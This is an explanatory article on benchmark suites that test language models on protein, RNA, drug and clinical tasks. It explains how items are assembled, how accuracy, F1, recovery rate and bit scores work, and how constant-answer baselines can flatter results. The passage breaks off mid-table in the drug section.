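# Benchmark suites for testing language models across biology and medicine: what the tasks ask and how they are scored

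## What are these benchmark suites, and how are they built?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage one small piece at a time. Developers train these models further to follow instructions, so that they can answer users' questions. GPT-4o, Llama and DeepSeek are well-known examples. The text given to the model is called the prompt.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions and a rule for scoring the answers. Testers give several models the same questions, score every answer by that rule and compare the totals. A benchmark suite is a collection of benchmarks, each with its own data and scoring rule, that testers run on the same models. A suite for biology and medicine may cover protein sequences, drug interactions, licensing exams and hospital notes. Each question or case in a benchmark is called an item.

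*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a suite for clinical work from a team centred at Stanford University, gives each item a context, an instruction, a marking rule and usually a reference answer. One example comes from HeadQA, a set of Spanish exam questions. A six-year-old boy has diarrhoea and abdominal pain, his stool contains a packet of parasite eggs, and the model must choose among four drugs. The reference answer is D, albendazole, and only that letter earns the point. In another example, the model must summarise a patient's worried message about arm pain and a doctor's reply. Many different summaries would be acceptable, so three other language models grade the text.

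### Biology and medicine as text

Medical tasks need little conversion to text, since exam questions, case histories and discharge letters are already prose. Biology needs more, but biologists did most of that work long before language models existed. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and each of the 20 common kinds has its own letter, so a protein can be written as a string of letters. RNA needs only four letters, A, C, G and U. In the dot-bracket notation for RNA folding, a dot marks an unpaired base and two matching brackets mark a pair, so "((...))" describes a small loop closed by two pairs. For drugs and other small molecules, chemists use SMILES, which writes atoms and bonds as one line of characters, so that ethanol is "CCO". With these notations, a question such as "does this RNA bind this protein?" fits into an ordinary prompt, so the same model can be tested on it and on a medical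 licensing exam.

The translation is imperfect because models cut text into tokens, which often span several characters. A single token can contain several capital letters, which makes the individual amino acids harder to tell apart. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* that this is why the layout of a sequence in the prompt affects the answer. Several of the examples below come from their suite, Bio-benchmark.

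### From an answer to a number

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items that the model answers correctly. In Bio-benchmark, Llama 3.1 70B chose the right option on 43 of 50 Taiwanese exam questions, an accuracy of 86%.

Accuracy works badly when the answer is a list. Suppose a clinical note mentions eight symptoms, and a model lists ten, of which six are right. Its precision, the share of given answers that are right, is 6/10 = 0.60. Its recall, the share of right answers that it gave, is 6/8 = 0.75. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

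F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model can't gain by listing everything it can think of. A list of 100 terms that included all eight symptoms would have perfect recall but an F1 of only about 0.15.

Neither number means much without a baseline. One baseline is the chance level, the average score from random guessing, which is 20% with five options and 50% with two. A score of 45% is more than double the chance level on five-option questions but below it on yes-or-no questions. Bio-benchmark's drug interaction task has 86 types of interaction, so a random guess would be right about 1.2% of the time.

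The constant-answer baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer, is often harder to beat than chance. If 90 of 100 molecules in a test fail to stop a bacterium, a program that always answers "not potent" scores 90%, although the chance level for two options is 50%. Test builders can lower this baseline by balancing the classes. Jiang and colleagues did this for their RNA-binding task by choosing balanced sets of sequences that do and do not bind, so a constant answer should earn about half the points.

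Scores also depend on whether the prompt includes solved examples. A zero-shot prompt has none, and a few-shot prompt places a few, often five, before the question. In one task, naming the species a protein comes from, GPT-4o scored 9% with no examples and 76.5% with five. Neither kind of prompt changes the model, whereas fine-tuning trains it further on examples of the task.

### From single tests to suites

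For years, researchers who applied language processing to biomedicine worked on one dataset at a time. In a typical dataset, annotators had marked every chemical name in a set of research abstracts, and teams competed by fine-tuning a model to find those names. In *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) gathered 12 datasets covering six applications: finding names, finding relations between the named things, sorting documents by topic, answering questions, summarising and simplifying. The best earlier specialist models, each fine-tuned for its own dataset, averaged 0.65 on a mixture of metrics. GPT-4, given five examples, averaged 0.49 but scored higher than the specialist models on both question-answering datasets.

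Results on a single dataset reveal little about other skills. The survey *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of QiZhenGPT-eval, a Chinese test whose only task is to identify the diseases that a given drug suits. According to the survey, integrated collections followed because such tests were too narrow. CBLUE combined five Chinese medical language tasks, and PromptCBLUE recast 16 such tasks as prompts. *MedBench* (2024) then reached 300,901 questions across 43 clinical specialties, with the questions and correct answers kept on physically separate systems. General-purpose models also made suites easier to run, because testers can add tasks without training a new model for each one.

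Saturation, the point at which the best models leave almost no room for improvement, was another reason to build new suites. Bedi and colleagues put the best results on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, at about 99%. They also cite a review of how researchers had tested language models in health care, which found that only about 5% of the evaluations used real patient records and around 64% covered only licensing exams and diagnosis. *Medmarks* (2026) introduces an open suite of 30 medical benchmarks, with results for 61 models, for similar reasons. It describes older suites as saturated, reliant on restricted data or covering too few models.

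*K-Bench* (2026) traces a similar progression in benchmarks for laboratory biology. LAB-Bench (2024) covered literature, lab protocols, sequence manipulation and figures. LABBench2 (2026) moved to free-response questions in more realistic settings. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) went further by marking each free answer against a rubric, a list of criteria and points specific to that task.

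Medical benchmark suites vary widely in size, and a larger suite is not necessarily better. *Sage-Med* (2026) reports results on 61 public medical benchmarks containing 222 tasks. For *InclusionMed*, from the same month, the InclusionMed Collaboration (2026) audited 388 candidate benchmarks, tried to reproduce results independently, and kept four. It then added a private benchmark of its own.

### The making of Bio-benchmark

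Bio-benchmark shows in some detail what the builder of a broad suite has to decide. Jiang and colleagues divided it into seven domains with 30 tasks in all:

- proteins (four tasks)
- RNA (five)
- RNA-binding proteins (one)
- drugs (three)
- electronic health records (three)
- general medical questions (ten)
- traditional Chinese medicine (four)

They wrote few of the questions themselves. Most items come from existing databases and exam collections, and the work lay in choosing and trimming.

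For proteins they drew on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined molecular structures. They had observed that existing test sets often contain overlapping data, so they first removed duplicates, which would count the same success or failure twice. They then limited the length of the sequences, because long ones take more computing, and sampled at random according to length so that both short and long chains appear. The resulting data supports two tasks. In one, the model is given a sequence and predicts its secondary structure, meaning the local shape at each position, such as helix or strand. In the other, called inverse folding, it is given a secondary structure and has to write a sequence that would fold that way.

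The team prepared the RNA data in much the same way. The structures come from bpRNA, a dataset of RNA sequences with their base pairs, from which they dropped every sequence longer than 1,024 nucleotides. For the function-prediction task, they sampled from RNAcentral, a large RNA sequence database, following the distribution of its entries across functions and families. This keeps the sample diverse but also carries over any overrepresentation in the database.

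For the RNA-binding protein task, the team grouped proteins by the part of the molecule that binds RNA, then picked proteins from each group. The prompt also names the species, because the same protein can behave differently in different organisms. For the drug-target task, they chose drugs whose structures don't overlap and targets with low sequence similarity, so that a model should gain little on one pair from knowing a closely related one.

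The records in MIMIC, a widely used hospital database, come mainly from intensive care and emergency departments, and privacy rules restrict their use. Jiang and colleagues therefore used three other sources, in which a model diagnoses a patient from history and test results, works through a clinical case, or writes a medical report from a conversation between doctor and patient.

Exams made it easier to find questions for general medicine. The suite draws on MedQA (mainland China, Taiwan and the United States), MedMCQA (India) and HeadQA (Spain). Most of these questions are multiple-choice, which the suite's developers accept as a compromise. They also added four sets of health questions that call for long answers. The traditional Chinese medicine tasks include exam questions in Classical Chinese and a set of real clinical cases.

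The main results table covers 28 of the 30 tasks. The paper reports the other two separately; they ask the model to write a new protein or RNA sequence for a named family. The 28 tasks have between 50 and 300 items each, 3,967 in total. RNA accounts for 980 items, traditional Chinese medicine for 785, proteins for 728, general medicine for 712, drugs for 204 and RNA-binding proteins for 70. In the smallest tasks, one item changes the score by two percentage points.

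Jiang and colleagues tested six general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Large 2, Qwen 2.5 72B, Yi 1.5 34B and InternLM 2.5 20B. They did not fine-tune the models, because they wanted to measure what general training alone made possible, but they concede that fine-tuning might improve results in practice. They tested each model zero-shot and then few-shot, with five examples for most tasks and ten for the family-writing ones. A typical prompt assigns the model the role of an expert, includes any examples, and requests numbered reasoning steps followed by an answer.

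Testing six models under two conditions, with one reply per item, produces about 47,600 replies across the 28 tasks. That is too many for people to reasonably read, so the team trained a program, BioFinder, to extract the final answers. BioFinder also makes some extraction errors.

Scoring depends on the task. Exams, drug tasks and most prediction tasks use accuracy. Inverse folding and protein structure tasks use the recovery rate, the share of positions where the prediction matches the reference, so 50 matches in a chain of 200 give 25%. RNA structure tasks use F1. Tasks that ask the model to write a sequence from a given family use a bit score, which measures how well a sequence fits a known family. Long answers are scored on several measures of overlap and quality.

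All six models date from 2024, so their scores describe only that generation. By November 2026, OpenAI had retired GPT-4o, the best known of them, and the *Sage-Med* team had to replace it as a grader.

### Other ways to fill a suite

BioMol-LLM-Bench is the closest to Bio-benchmark in method. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assembled it from existing databases in *The limits of bio-molecular modeling with large language models*. It covers molecules rather than patients, with separate levels for plain text, single small molecules, single proteins and interactions between molecules. The team removed duplicates and checked that the molecule and protein strings were valid. They then had a language model rate each entry's relevance to the field between 0 and 1, to filter out irrelevant entries, and sampled within classes to reduce imbalance, which directly affects the constant-answer baseline.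 Their scoring also records output validity, the share of replies in the required form.

Bedi and colleagues started with a list of what clinicians do. They took 98 tasks from a published review, asked 29 clinicians what was missing, and arrived at 121 tasks in 22 subcategories before looking for data. Of the 35 benchmarks, 17 already existed, five came from datasets that nobody had yet turned into a test for language models, and 13 were new. The benchmarks cover a wide range of tasks, but 15 of the 22 subcategories have only one benchmark. Fourteen benchmarks are private, to protect patients and to keep the items out of future training data, so outsiders cannot inspect them.

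Language models can write test questions too. *LingLanMedBench* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a suite for traditional Chinese medicine, used Qwen3-32B to turn a database of linked medical facts and the records of patent medicines into questions, which licensed practitioners then reviewed. This process produced nearly 11,800 of the suite's 25,620 items. Qwen3-32B was also one of the 14 models tested, so it may have had an advantage on the questions it wrote.

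For LifeSciBench, 173 scientists with doctorates and industry experience wrote every task from scratch, a slow process that keeps the number of tasks small. According to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), 53% of the tasks require using at least one attached file, such as a figure, table or sequence.

| Suite | What it covers | Size | Form of the answer | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio-benchmark, by Jiang and colleagues | Proteins, RNA, drugs, patient records, medical exams, traditional Chinese medicine | 30 tasks; 3,967 items in the 28 main ones | Options, labels, sequences, long text | Accuracy, recovery rate, F1, bit score, text similarity, AI grading |
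| BioMol-LLM-Bench, by Xu and colleagues | Small molecules, proteins and their interactions | 26 tasks, 4,155 items | Labels, numbers, sequences and text | Accuracy, size of error, similarity to the reference, output validity |
| MedHELM, by Bedi and colleagues | Clinical decisions, notes, patient communication, research, administration | 35 benchmarks | Fixed answers in 22, free text in 13 | Exact match, F1, tests of generated code, jury of three AI models |
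| Medmarks, in *Medmarks* | Medical questions, information extraction, calculations, clinical reasoning | 30 benchmarks | Fixed answers and free text | Checkable answers, AI judge |
| LingLanMedBench, by Hua and colleagues | Traditional Chinese medicine, from licensing questions to prescriptions | 13 subtasks, 25,620 items | Options, gap-filling, lists of terms, prescriptions with doses | Accuracy, F1, dosage error |
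| LifeSciBench, by Liu and colleagues | Research work in biology and drug development | 750 tasks | Free text, often from attached files | Rubric points; a pass needs 70% |

Question counts are not directly comparable across suites. A multiple-choice item yields one mark, right or wrong, whereas a LifeSciBench task has 25 criteria on average. LifeSciBench has the fewest questions of these suites, but its 19,020 criteria require nearly five times as many separate judgements as the 28 main tasks of Bio-benchmark. A larger benchmark also does not necessarily count for more in a suite's overall result. MedHELM, for example, gives each of its 35 benchmarks equal weight in its overall average.

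## What do protein and RNA tasks ask, and how good are the answers?

Bio-benchmark has ten protein, RNA and binding tasks. In some, the model describes a sequence, and in others it writes one. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the six models that Jiang and colleagues tested, all from 2024, and the average score from random guessing.

| Task | Items | Metric | No examples | Five examples | Random guessing |
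|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein secondary structure | 264 | Recovery rate | 4.0–25.1% | 24.0–34.3% | 12.5% |
| Protein inverse folding | 264 | Recovery rate | 1.5–7.0% | 4.6–7.0% | 5% |
| RNA inverse folding | 200 | Recovery rate | 13.0–20.6% | 21.7–27.2% | 25% |
| RNA base pairing | 200 | F1 | 0.0–0.7% | 0.1–2.3% | Below 1% |
| Guide-RNA efficiency | 300 | Accuracy | 0.0–36.7% | 0.0–39.3% | Depends on the margin allowed |
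| RNA-protein binding | 70 | Accuracy | 44.3–57.1% | 47.1–71.4% | 50% |

The table leaves out four tasks. In two of them, the model must name the species of a protein or the function of an RNA. Accuracy on these two depends almost entirely on whether the prompt contains solved examples (at most 12% without them, 72% to 91% with five). The other two, the family-design tasks, are scored with bit scores.

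### The shape of a protein chain

In the secondary-structure task, the answer is a string with one letter for each position in the protein, and the prompt asks for a notation with eight letters. H marks the commonest kind of helix, E a strand, T a turn and C a stretch with no regular shape. Suppose the reference and the model's answer for a chain of ten amino acids are:

```
Reference  CHHHHHHTCC
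Answer     CCHHHHTTCC
```

The letters agree at eight of the ten positions, so the recovery rate is 80%. Answering HHHHHHHHHH, which takes no knowledge of proteins, would score 60%, because the chain is mostly helix.

In large collections of protein structures, roughly a third of all positions are ordinary helix, so answering H at every position would probably score close to the best result in the table, 34% by Llama 3.1 70B. The scores are therefore weak evidence that any of the six models could predict a structure, even though every model that saw five examples did clearly better than the 12.5% expected from random guessing among eight letters.

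### Writing a sequence to fit a shape

Inverse folding is the reverse task, in which the model predicts the amino acids from the shape string. A position counts as recovered if the model's amino acid matches the one in the natural protein. Random guessing among 20 amino acids scores 5%, and the best result was 7.0%, from Qwen 2.5 72B without examples. Leucine (L), the most common amino acid, makes up 9–10% of most protein collections, so answering L at every position would probably have beaten all six models.

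A low recovery rate doesn't prove that a design is bad. Many different sequences fold into the same pattern of helices and strands, and the shape string leaves out how those parts pack together in space, so a model could write a good protein that matches few letters of the natural one.

Dropping a single letter can also reduce the score to zero. Suppose the model reproduces the sequence MKTAYLVDGS but leaves out the opening M. Every remaining letter sits one place too early, and none of the ten positions matches. The same mistake in the shape string above would lower the score by only 40 points, because a helix is a run of identical letters. Software can avoid this problem by aligning the two sequences before comparing them. The definition that Jiang and colleagues give, "the proportion of relevant instances accurately retrieved", doesn't specify whether their software does this.

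For RNA, guessing randomly among the four letters scores 25%. Only two of the twelve results were higher, 26.3% for Llama 3.1 70B and 27.2% for InternLM 2.5 20B, both with five examples. Without examples, all six models scored below 25%. The most likely cause is replies that were too short or contained no readable sequence, since these miss points that a random string of the full length would get.

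A more natural test of a designed RNA is whether it folds into the target. Specialists use a folding program to predict the most stable structure of each design and compare it with the target. *GoForth* (2026), which presents language models built for RNA design, reports such results for several systems. RNA-Design-LM, the strongest on complete structures, wrote 100 candidates for each target, and for 80.5% of the targets at least one candidate's predicted structure matched. This figure isn't comparable to the 27%, because a design can match the target structure exactly and still share only a quarter of its letters with the natural RNA.

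### Which RNA letters pair up

Base-pair prediction gives the model an RNA sequence and asks for the dot-bracket string. The F1 score treats the answer as a list of pairs, so a pair counts only if both of its ends are right. Take the sequence GGCAAAAGCC, in which the first three letters pair with the last three:

```
Sequence   GGCAAAAGCC
Reference  (((....)))
Answer A   ((......))
Answer B   (((...))).
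```

The reference contains three pairs, joining positions 1 and 10, 2 and 9, and 3 and 8. Answer A has two pairs, both correct, so its precision is 2/2 and its recall is 2/3. Its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.67 / (1 + 0.67) = 0.80. Answer B closes its brackets one place too early, which pairs 1 with 9, 2 with 8, and 3 with 7. None of these pairs is in the reference, so its F1 is 0. B still matches the reference at eight of ten positions, so its recovery rate would be 80%.

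On this measure the six models scored between 0 and 2.3%, at or barely above chance. A chain of 100 letters has 4,950 possible pairs, of which perhaps 30 are real, so naming 30 pairs at random would earn an average F1 of about 0.6%. To do well, a model has to keep count of positions across a long string, which is hard when it reads several letters as one token. Jiang and colleagues remark that the models did better at RNA inverse folding than at RNA structure prediction. The gap comes from the scoring, since random letters earn 25% in inverse folding and random pairs earn almost nothing in structure prediction.

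Some specialists relax the rule by allowing a pair to be off by one position at one end. *RIBOSPAN* (2026), on a language model trained only on RNA, includes F1 results with this tolerance. Under it, Answer B's score rises from 0 to perfect. F1 scores for RNA structure are therefore comparable only if they use the same tolerance.

### Designing a member of a family

Pfam and Rfam are databases that sort proteins and RNAs into families of evolutionary relatives. In the design tasks, the prompt names the family only by its identifier, such as PF01713. The bit score compares how well the model's sequence fits that family with how well it fits a random background.

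A simple version goes position by position. Divide the frequency of the letter in the family by its frequency in proteins generally, take the logarithm to base 2, and add up the results:

bit score = Σ log₂(frequency in the family / frequency in the background)

Suppose a protein family has only three positions, and every amino acid has a background frequency of 5%. The language model writes GAP. At the first position, 80% of family members have G, which is 16 times the background and gives 4 bits. At the second, 40% have A, which is 8 times the background and gives 3 bits. At the third, only 1.25% have P, which is a quarter of the background and gives −2 bits. The total is 5 bits, so the sequence is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely under the family model as under the background.

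Real programs add penalties for gaps and insertions, and Infernal, the standard program for RNA families, also scores paired positions together. BLAST, which compares one sequence with another, converts its raw score into bits in a similar way. Database size matters only at the next step, when a program converts the bits into an E-value, the number of equally good matches expected by chance. Jiang and colleagues, however, describe the bit score itself as normalised by database size.

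Without examples, every model scored zero. With ten real members of the family in the prompt, the models averaged 72.6 on proteins and 40.8 on RNA, and GPT-4o reached 87 on proteins. Jiang and colleagues misleadingly write these figures as percentages, but they are bit scores, which can exceed 100 and grow with the length of the family because every well-matched position adds to the sum. A score of 87 could be excellent for a short family and poor for a long one, and the gap between proteins and RNA may reflect the choice of families more than the models' skill.

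A larger doubt is that a model could earn the full score of a genuine family member by repeating one of the ten examples, changing a few of its letters, or joining the first half of one example to the second half of another. The models' score of zero without examples also suggests that they knew little about the families from their identifiers. A fair check would also score the ten examples and report how closely each new sequence resembles the nearest one. Copying can inflate scores elsewhere in the field too. *RumiFold* (2026), on a language model trained to fold proteins, cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which looking up similar training proteins matched or beat trained protein language models on text benchmarks. *RumiFold* therefore splits its results by how closely each test protein resembles the training data.

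### Guide RNAs and binding

A guide RNA leads the CRISPR cutting enzyme to a chosen place in the genome, and some guides work far better than others. In the guide-RNA task, the model reads the guide's sequence and predicts its efficiency as a percentage. InternLM 2.5 20B scored 36.7% without examples and 0% with five, while GPT-4o rose from 0.7% to 39.3%. Part of the problem is the metric, because accuracy on a numeric answer depends on how close the answer must be to count as correct. If many guides in the test have nearly the same efficiency, a model that repeats one well-chosen value could get a third of the answers right, and this looks like a better explanation for the swings than skill. A rank correlation, which compares the model's ordering of the guides with the true ordering, would avoid this problem because repeating one value doesn't rank the guides.

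The binding task gives the model a protein's name but not its sequence, so the model has to recognize the name. Accuracy on the 70 balanced yes-or-no items averaged 53% across models and prompts. On a test this small, random guessing would score between 38% and 62% about 95% of the time, and eleven of the twelve results fall in that range. The exception is Mistral Large 2, which scored 71% with five examples in the prompt. That is unlikely to be luck, even as the best of twelve results, but a larger test would be needed to confirm it.

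### General models beside specialised ones

*Biology-Instructions* (He, Ren and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test of this kind for general models. It has 21 tasks on DNA, RNA, proteins and pairs of molecules, with about 245,000 test items and more than three million training items. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and several open models of about seven to nine billion parameters all scored close to chance. He, Ren and colleagues also trained their own model, ChatMultiOmics, starting from Llama 3.1 8B, and listed the best published result from a specialised model for each task.

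| Task | Metric | Guessing | GPT-4o | ChatMultiOmics | Best specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class of a non-coding RNA, 13 options | Accuracy | 7.7 | 5.6 | 63.1 | 85.7 |
| Enzyme function | Best F1 | Near 0 | 5.9 | 19.8 | 88.9 |
| Protein solubility | Accuracy | 50 | 51.7 | 63.0 | 77.0 |
| RNA-protein interaction | Matthews correlation | 0 | 1.2 | 74.3 | 93.2 |
| Guide-RNA efficiency | Rank correlation | 0 | −3.3 | 0.0 | 44.1 |

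All values are on a scale where 100 is perfect. The Matthews correlation, used for yes-or-no tasks, is 0 for guessing or always giving the same answer, so a model can't raise its score by favoring the more common answer in an unbalanced test.

The binding comparison is the most informative because the model receives both sequences and the test has 4,164 items rather than 70. GPT-4o still performed at chance, while a specialised program scored 93. Even specialised programs are mediocre on guide RNAs, and ChatMultiOmics learned nothing useful from its 1,453 training examples.

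The general models may have lacked training on raw biological sequences. When He and colleagues trained the Llama model behind ChatMultiOmics only on questions and answers, it scored 1.6 on RNA-protein interaction and 0 on RNA classes. When they first trained it on about four million raw DNA, RNA and protein sequences, it scored 70.8 and 62.8 after the same question-and-answer training. Specialised models learn in much the same order. According to the review *Machine Learning for RNA Secondary Structure Prediction* (2025), an RNA language model first learns to fill in hidden letters across huge collections of unlabelled sequences. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller labelled set for one task, often with a small extra network that makes the prediction.

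The comparison between general and specialised models is somewhat unequal because specialised models train on many more solved examples. For RNA base pairing, for instance, *COMET* (Ren, Han and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for specialised sequence models, provides 10,814 training sequences and 1,305 test sequences from bpRNA, the collection Bio-benchmark also uses. A general model in Bio-benchmark sees at most five solved examples. The specialised models' scores show what a properly trained program can predict from the sequence, but a general model that scores far lower has not necessarily reached its own limit.

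The prompts in *Biology-Instructions* also restricted the general models. GPT-4o had to begin with its answer, and the open models were told not to explain. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, scored about the same as GPT-4o on nine of these tasks in *Rethinking Multi-Omics LLMs from the Perspective of Omics-Encoding*, a submission to a 2026 machine-learning conference. It averaged 13.2, against 13.1 for GPT-4o. Guessing would average about 12, because three of the nine tasks use accuracy or a similar metric on which guesses earn points. Size also made little difference. Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 11.2, and the 32-billion version averaged 12.6.

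### What newer models pick up from raw DNA

*GenomeQA* (Long, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on raw DNA. Its 5,200 questions cover human and other sequences between 6 and 1,000 letters long. Half are yes-or-no questions (chance is 50%) and half have four options (chance is 25%). The prompt contained hints about what to look for but no solved examples, and models that could reason before answering were allowed to. Gemini 3 Pro did best, averaging 66.3% on the yes-or-no questions and 60.9% on the four-option ones. GPT-5.1 scored 60.8% and 52.3%.

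The scores behind these averages vary widely by task. On four-option questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 92% at matching short DNA motifs to the proteins that bind them, and 77% at telling whether a fragment came from a virus, a prokaryote or a eukaryote. On histone marks, chemical tags on the proteins that package DNA, it scored 38%. On splice sites, the places where cells cut RNA copies of genes, it scored 33% with four options and exactly 50% on yes-or-no questions.

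The splice-site questions are a useful control. For questions about whether a splice site was present, Long and colleagues made the negative examples by shuffling real sequences while preserving the frequency of each pair of neighbouring letters. A model therefore couldn't find the answer by comparing how much G and C the sequences had. On the yes-or-no version, all six models scored between 47.6% and 54.4%. In the other tasks, models seem to have relied heavily on letter counts and familiar motifs. Long and colleagues read 200 of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers and attributed 47% to relying too much on general motifs and 32% to relying too much on overall letter composition. In another 13%, the model cited a stretch of DNA that was not in the sequence.

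Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.1's score on the four-option questions from 44.0% to 52.3% and Qwen3-Max's from 40.8% to 45.3%. But the models struggled to combine biological knowledge with reading a sequence. When a question named CTCF, a protein that helps fold DNA into loops, GPT-5.1 picked the right sequence 64% of the time. When the question described the loops without naming CTCF, the score on the same sequences fell to 27%, close to chance. GPT-5.1 could presumably recall what CTCF does, since this is textbook biology, so the drop came from failing to connect the description to a pattern in the DNA letters.

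Models can also score well without explaining their answers. *Tool-Augmented On-Policy Distillation for LLM Domain Adaptation in Sequence-Based Omics Tasks* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OmicsBench, a set of 1,160 questions on DNA, RNA and proteins. The paper scores 17 models on their predictions and on how much of an expert-written list of evidence, such as a particular motif, their replies mention. Models trained on scientific data usually predicted better. ChatMultiOmics classified 83% of non-coding RNAs correctly, against 24% for Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model on that task. But the general models' replies included more of the evidence. ChatNT, a DNA model, had a Matthews correlation of 87 on chemical marks in DNA, yet its replies mentioned none of the evidence. Ying and colleagues suspect that such models rely on statistical shortcuts. Brevity must explain part of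 the result, since the scientific models' replies averaged 47 tokens and the general models' averaged 857. Even the replies from Grok 4, the best model on this measure, mentioned only 21% of the evidence.

### Current models on raw protein sequences

Results changed in 2026, at least for proteins. In November, Mungall and Joachimiak tested Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Neon and the older Claude Opus 4.6 on bare amino-acid sequences, without tools (*General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, 2026).

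One test used protein structures that the Protein Data Bank had released since August 2026. For 12 of these proteins, the archive held no close relative from before June, so a model was less likely to have seen the answer. The models had to label each position as helix, strand or coil. Fable 5.2 got 76% right, Opus 5.5 73%, Neon 69% and Opus 4.6 54%. The baseline was 57%, the score for labelling every position with that protein's most common shape. This is harder to beat than a fixed answer for all proteins, and three models beat it by 12 points or more. The scores can't be compared directly with the 34% in Bio-benchmark, which uses eight shapes and other proteins, but the 2024 models probably did no better than a constant answer.

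The models also had to name pairs of positions that lie far apart in the chain but touch in the folded protein. About 2% of random guesses would be right, compared with 37% of Fable 5.2's answers, 28% of Neon's and 19% of Opus 5.5's.

In another test, the models named the Pfam families present in a protein and marked where each one began and ended. Fable 5.2 named at least one correct family for 39 of 45 sampled proteins, Opus 5.5 for 35, Neon for 20 and Opus 4.6 for 7. Mungall and Joachimiak then shuffled the letters of those proteins and of 15 others from obscure families. Because shuffling changes only the order of the letters, a model that reads the sequence should find no family. Opus 4.6 still reported one in 28 of the 60 shuffled sequences, Fable 5.2 in one, and the other two in none. The newer models must have been responding to the order of the letters, which the GenomeQA models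 often failed to do.

In the sharpest test, Mungall and Joachimiak made 58 altered sequences from 38 enzymes, each time replacing one amino acid that the enzyme needs for its chemistry. For comparison, they made the same kind of change at a position with no known role. Fable 5.2 classified all 58 comparison sequences as active, but only 3 of the 58 in which a needed amino acid was replaced. The altered sequences are new, so the model can't have simply recalled their database entries, though it might have recognised the original enzymes and remembered which positions matter. Nobody tested in a laboratory whether the altered enzymes had stopped working.

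Working out what an unfamiliar protein does is still much harder. Two Claude models graded the answers for 12 new proteins and judged that Fable 5.2 named the function correctly for five, Opus 5.5 for four and Neon for two. The newer models stated their wrong answers as confidently as their correct ones. Fable 5.2 labelled 82% of one protein's positions correctly, but answering "helix" throughout would have scored 87%, because that protein is almost all helix. The model also got none of the protein's contacts right and assigned it to the wrong enzyme family.

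These tests are small, with 12 to 68 items each. For the structure and family tests, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 ran through a command-line tool that may have given them extra context or access to connected tools. Neon had no access to tools and still beat the baselines, so outside help is unlikely to explain the whole result.

### Against specialists, and with tools

Mungall and Joachimiak didn't run AlphaFold or any other dedicated predictor on their proteins, so their results show progress over chance but not how far the general models still trail. They describe two other tests that come closer to a direct comparison. Tu and Chen had models predict the next amino acid in proteins from little-studied families, and Fable 5.2 was right 58.8% of the time, comparable to dedicated protein language models. When Mungall and Joachimiak repeated the test on some of the same questions, Fable 5.2 reached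 only 41% even at a high reasoning setting, against 12% on shuffled sequences, and Neon did no better on real sequences than on shuffled ones. In the other test, PG-LLM, thirteen general models ranked variants of a protein by how well the variants work, in 276 tasks without tools. The best general model beat most of the specialised predictors that use only the sequence, but the best specialised predictor was still ahead.

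Tools change what such a test measures. A general model that can run a folding program will report a good structure, but mostly because of the program. *Calpha* (2026) describes a system of this kind, built on a Qwen model that can pass a protein to a specialised structure module. The module's output reached an average TM-score of 0.90 on one set of known structures and 0.64 on a harder set from CASP16, a structure-prediction contest. A TM-score compares two three-dimensional shapes on a scale from 0 to 1, and values above 0.5 usually mean the same overall fold. The language model does contribute, because the module gets all its information about the protein from the language model's internal states. However, the protein training lowered accuracy on a 350-question sample of a general knowledge test from 77.4% to 70.3%.

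Tools can also help during training. Ying and colleagues had AI agents use sequence-search programs and biological databases to work out answers and supporting evidence, then trained smaller Qwen models on this material to answer without tools. Their 27-billion-parameter model made better predictions on five of the six OmicsBench tasks than a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model without this training, and it cited more of the evidence.

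## What do drug tasks ask, and what do their scores hide?

Most drugs have a few dozen atoms, far fewer than proteins, and benchmarks usually write them in SMILES, a one-line notation for atoms and bonds. The table gives an example of each common kind of drug task. The antibacterial item comes from Bio-benchmark, and the others are simple illustrations.

| Task | Example question | Reference answer | Usual metric |
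|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-drug interaction | What happens when a patient takes warfarin with ibuprofen? | Higher risk of bleeding | Accuracy |
| Drug-target interaction | Does imatinib bind the protein ABL1? | 1 (yes) | Accuracy or area under the ROC curve |
| Antibacterial activity | Is the molecule whose SMILES string begins `Cc1c(Br)c(=O)` potent against *Acinetobacter baumannii*? | Not potent | Accuracy or area under the ROC curve |
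| Property prediction | How much does the free energy change when ethanol, `CCO`, moves from air into water? | −5.0 kcal/mol | Mean absolute error |
| Molecule generation | What forms when acetic acid, `CC(=O)O`, reacts with ethanol, `CCO`? | `CCOC(C)=O`, ethyl acetate | Fingerprint similarity or exact match |

SMILES is awkward for a language model. Brackets mark side branches, and a pair of matching digits marks two atoms that join to close a ring, so atoms far apart in the string can be neighbours in the molecule. Jiang and colleagues compare the true and predicted counts of each kind of atom in eight drug molecules. The nitrogen count is right for all eight, but the carbon count for only three. Carbon is the most common letter in these strings, and one token often covers several of them.

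### Antibacterial activity and the constant answer

Bio-benchmark has three drug tasks. The table shows the accuracy of all six models, in percent, first without solved examples and then with five.

| Model | Drug-drug (86 items) | Drug-target (60 items) | Antibacterial (58 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.5 → 33.7 | 43.3 → 70.0 | 70.7 → 84.5 |
| InternLM 2.5 20B | 12.8 → 10.5 | 40.0 → 73.3 | 81.0 → 84.5 |
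| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.0 → 36.0 | 51.7 → 61.7 | 12.1 → 86.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 25.6 → 36.0 | 10.0 → 50.0 | 48.3 → 91.4 |
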